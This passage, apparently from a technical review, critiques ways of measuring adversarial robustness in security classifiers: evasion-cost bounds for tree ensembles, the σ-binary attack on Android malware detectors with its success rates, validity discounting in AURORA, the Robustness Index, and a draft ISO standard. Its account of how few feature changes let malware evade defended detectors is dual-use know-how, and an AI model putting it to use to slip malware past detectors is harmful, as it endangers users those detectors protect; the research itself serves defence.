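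The cost of a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimal cost, and this greedy search may miss a cheaper attack. In the two-tree example, raising a above 0.6 lowers the score as much as lowering a to 0.4, but once a has been raised, lowering b has no effect. On the card transactions, keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. This suggests that keeping only one candidate does little to reduce success within a budget, but it doesn't show that the costs were minimal. The search also tries numerical features only at points on a grid, so it can miss cheaper values between them.

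The average cost that Kireev and colleagues report covers only successful attacks, as ER does, but they report the success rate alongside it.

For tree ensembles, the boxes of Chen and colleagues can provide a lower bound on the cost of evasion. If changing a feature costs k dollars per unit, an attacker with B dollars can move it by at most B/k. A box with these ranges contains every change the attacker can afford, so if nothing in the box flips the decision, evasion costs more than B. In the two-tree example, if changing feature a costs $10 per unit and changing feature b costs $20, the cheapest evasion lowers a by 0.1 for $1 and b by 0.3 for $6, for a total of $7. The box method gives a lower bound of $6, which is $1 below the true cost because the box lets the attacker spend the whole budget on each feature.

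The main difficulty is knowing the prices. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on them, since a system that withstands an attacker who pays $5 per change also withstands one who pays $8. But if the real price falls to $2, the measured cost is too high. Their experiments also leave out features that depend on each other, so they don't show how to price a change to one feature that forces changes in others.

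### Counting changed features in Android malware

When every feature is either 0 or 1, the natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features that change. It equals the L1 norm of the change and the square of its L2 norm, and it requires no choice of scale. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) designed an attack called σ-binary that tries to minimize this distance.

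Gradient methods can't minimise a count directly because it changes in jumps. σ-binary therefore lets the features take fractional values during the search and replaces the count with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, a full change of 1 adds 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The attack minimises this sum together with a loss that rewards getting past the detector, and it repeatedly resets the smallest changes to zero.

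The fractions then have to become zeros and ones again. The usual method rounds at 0.5, so if an attack has raised 20 features from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns them all to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rank the features by how much the attack changed them and flip them one at a time until the detector accepts the app.

The choice of rounding method alone can determine whether a defence looks strong. On an undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of apps with the new method and 49% with the better of two older methods. On PAD-SMA, the most elaborate defence in the study, the success rates were 37% and 8%. An ER value computed from the fractional inputs, before rounding, would not depend on the rounding method, and none of those inputs would correspond to an app.

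They attacked eight detectors with 3,104 malicious Android apps, each described by 10,000 yes/no features of the kind DREBIN uses. The attacker knew everything about the detectors. Five of them had a second model that flags suspicious inputs, and the attacker had to get past both:

| Detector | Defence | Success with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
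| DNN | None | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | Second model | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | Second model | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | Second model | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | Second model | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | Adversarial training, one attack | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | Adversarial training, several attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | Adversarial training and second model | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

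A second model on its own gave almost no protection against this attacker. Adversarial training gave much more, with a median of 30 features instead of 4.

Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 gradient attacks succeeded on more than 16.55% of apps against PAD-SMA, even with no limit on the number of changes. σ-binary succeeded on 94.6%. The true minimal perturbation may be smaller than the one σ-binary finds, which is only an upper bound.

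Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call PAD-SMA the strongest defence in parts of the paper, but it came first only when there was no limit, and then by two percentage points. AT-MaxMA did better at both limits, and its median was more than twice as high. The figures without a limit are the least informative about robustness. Unless the permitted changes prevent it, an attacker with no limit could copy all the features of a harmless app, so a failed attack may be due more to the attack's search than to the defence.

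The medians cover only successful attacks. This hardly matters in the table, because nearly all the attacks succeeded, but it matters a great deal in a second experiment, where the attacker did not know about the second model and its alarms counted as detections. In that experiment, PAD-SMA let through only 3.3% of the attacks, with a median of 2 changes, while KDE let through 91.8%, with a median of 4. Judged by the median alone, PAD-SMA would look twice as fragile as KDE.

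Distances for a detector should also be reported with its false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every app would have no adversarial examples but would be useless. The undefended network wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless apps, compared with 9.6% for AT-MaxMA and 10.4% for PAD-SMA when the inputs PAD-SMA marks as suspicious are counted as malware.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi change feature vectors rather than apps, and rely on an approximate method to translate the changes back into real apps. Counting the altered features removes the problem of scale but doesn't measure the attacker's work, because one edit to a program can alter many features.

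### Discounting distant and invalid examples

Another approach keeps the usual attacks but gives less weight to unrealistic results. Silva's master's dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), presents AURORA, a tool for tabular data that adjusts existing measures in this way. An altered record counts for less if it is invalid or far from the original. Silva measures distance separately for numerical and categorical features.

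Suppose an attack changes the decision on all ten test records, but four of the altered records are invalid. The success rate is 100% if each invalid record counts as a full success, 80% if each counts as half a success (an illustrative weight), and 60% if each counts as a failure.

Silva tested a CatBoost model (an ensemble of trees) and a neural network. Most existing attacks, designed for images, did not produce valid or realistic records. When Silva adjusted the records to make them valid, the attacks succeeded less often. This agrees with Grini and colleagues' findings for network traffic and suggests that raw success rates on tabular data are often too high.

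Discounting for validity is easier to defend than discounting for distance. An invalid record can't occur, so the usual argument is for rejecting it altogether, as the system described by Simonetto and colleagues does. Giving it partial weight makes sense if a small repair would make it valid, but an evaluator can test that directly by repairing the record and rerunning the model.

The discount for distance rests on Silva's premise that effective adversarial examples should closely resemble the original. Kireev and colleagues reject this premise for tabular data. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 transaction past a detector instead of a $200 one makes more money with a larger change. If nobody inspects the records, a discount for distance makes the model look more robust against attacks that still succeed.

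AURORA reports two robustness scores. One is for general use, and the other, for high-stakes settings, includes only the most successful attacks. The second is closer to the idea of a minimal perturbation, because adding a weak attack to the test can't improve that score. However, neither score is a distance or a bound on one.

### The Robustness Index

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, summarise a whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Their Robustness Index is

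RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy when an attack can change each feature by up to ε. In other words, it is the average accuracy over all budgets up to ε_max.

Apart from the division by ε_max, this index is the area under the accuracy curve that *AttackBench* uses. With a perfect attack, a correctly classified input at distance d contributes d/ε_max, or 1 if d exceeds ε_max, and a misclassified input contributes 0. Suppose ε_max is 0.3 and, of four inputs, one is at distance 0.1, one is at 0.3, one is beyond 0.3 and one is misclassified. The index is then (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/(4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.58. Unlike ER, the index includes failed attacks in the average.

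The index also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. A model that classifies 70% of inputs correctly and keeps the same predictions under every perturbation within the limit has an index of 0.70. So does a model whose accuracy falls steadily from 100% with no perturbation to 40% at the limit. Reporting accuracy without an attack alongside the index helps to distinguish these cases.

Rajhans and Khawarey trained small neural networks on two datasets, one of phishing websites with 30 features and one of network traffic (UNSW-NB15) with 42. They tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 on standardised features, before and after adversarial training:

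| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | RI, FGSM | RI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, standard | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phishing, adversarially trained | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Traffic, standard | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Traffic, adversarially trained | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The last row can't describe a working attack. An attacker can always change nothing, so a good attack can't raise accuracy, and the index can't exceed 0.73. The average could reach 0.92 only if accuracy rose sharply under attack or the table contains an error. Gomes's gradient-masked network was also more accurate under a weak attack than without one. The gains from adversarial training in this study are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

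PGD also looks weaker than FGSM in every row, although it should be the stronger attack. On the phishing data at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was about 0.72 under PGD and 0.30 under FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its original value, even though the budget was larger than that for two thirds of the range. This limit seems a simpler explanation than the one Rajhans and Khawarey give, which is the way PGD's projection interacts with standardised features. Evaluators can reduce errors from weak attacks by taking the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves at the same or a smaller budget.

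Even with perfect attacks, the index would still have the scaling problems of the norm it uses. A budget of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. Flipping a yes/no feature takes at least two standard deviations, more than any budget in the test allows, so any change the attacks made to such a feature gave it an impossible value. Counts have a similar problem. The number of dashes in a web address was among the features to which the phishing model was most sensitive. If that number had a standard deviation of 3, the largest budget would allow a change of at most 0.9 dashes.

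Rajhans and Khawarey averaged the absolute loss gradient separately for each feature to find the sensitive ones. This is in effect local loss sensitivity (LLS) broken down by feature. It has the same faults as LLS, but it can show which features to examine first.

### What the draft ISO standard includes

In December 2025, ISO (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft names neither CLEVER nor ER, but under the heading of separability metrics it describes distance-based methods that estimate a lower bound on the minimal perturbation needed to change a network's decision. Its example obtains this bound by estimating a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory.

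That describes CLEVER, but the draft cites a 2022 paper on data separability instead of Weng and colleagues. That paper's score compares how well the classes separate under the correct labels and under the model's predictions, and does not use a Lipschitz constant. A reader who implemented the method from that reference would end up with a different measure.

The draft advises using such methods only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. This restriction is sensible because an estimated lower bound guarantees nothing, but it doesn't make the comparisons reliable, as the CLEVER scores in the Raspberry Pi study showed. The draft doesn't discuss gradient masking or the choice of sampling radius.

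For general adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, with attacks such as FGSM and PGD. It lists tabular data among the types that neural networks handle, but gives no rules for scaling mixed features or checking that altered records are valid. Some of its general requirements would help with both, since organisations must specify in advance which perturbations a system should withstand, justify them, and describe the data, including its ranges and categories. To do this properly for network traffic, an evaluator would have to say which features an attacker can change and by how much. The draft covers only neural networks, so it excludes the tree ensembles that often do best on such data.
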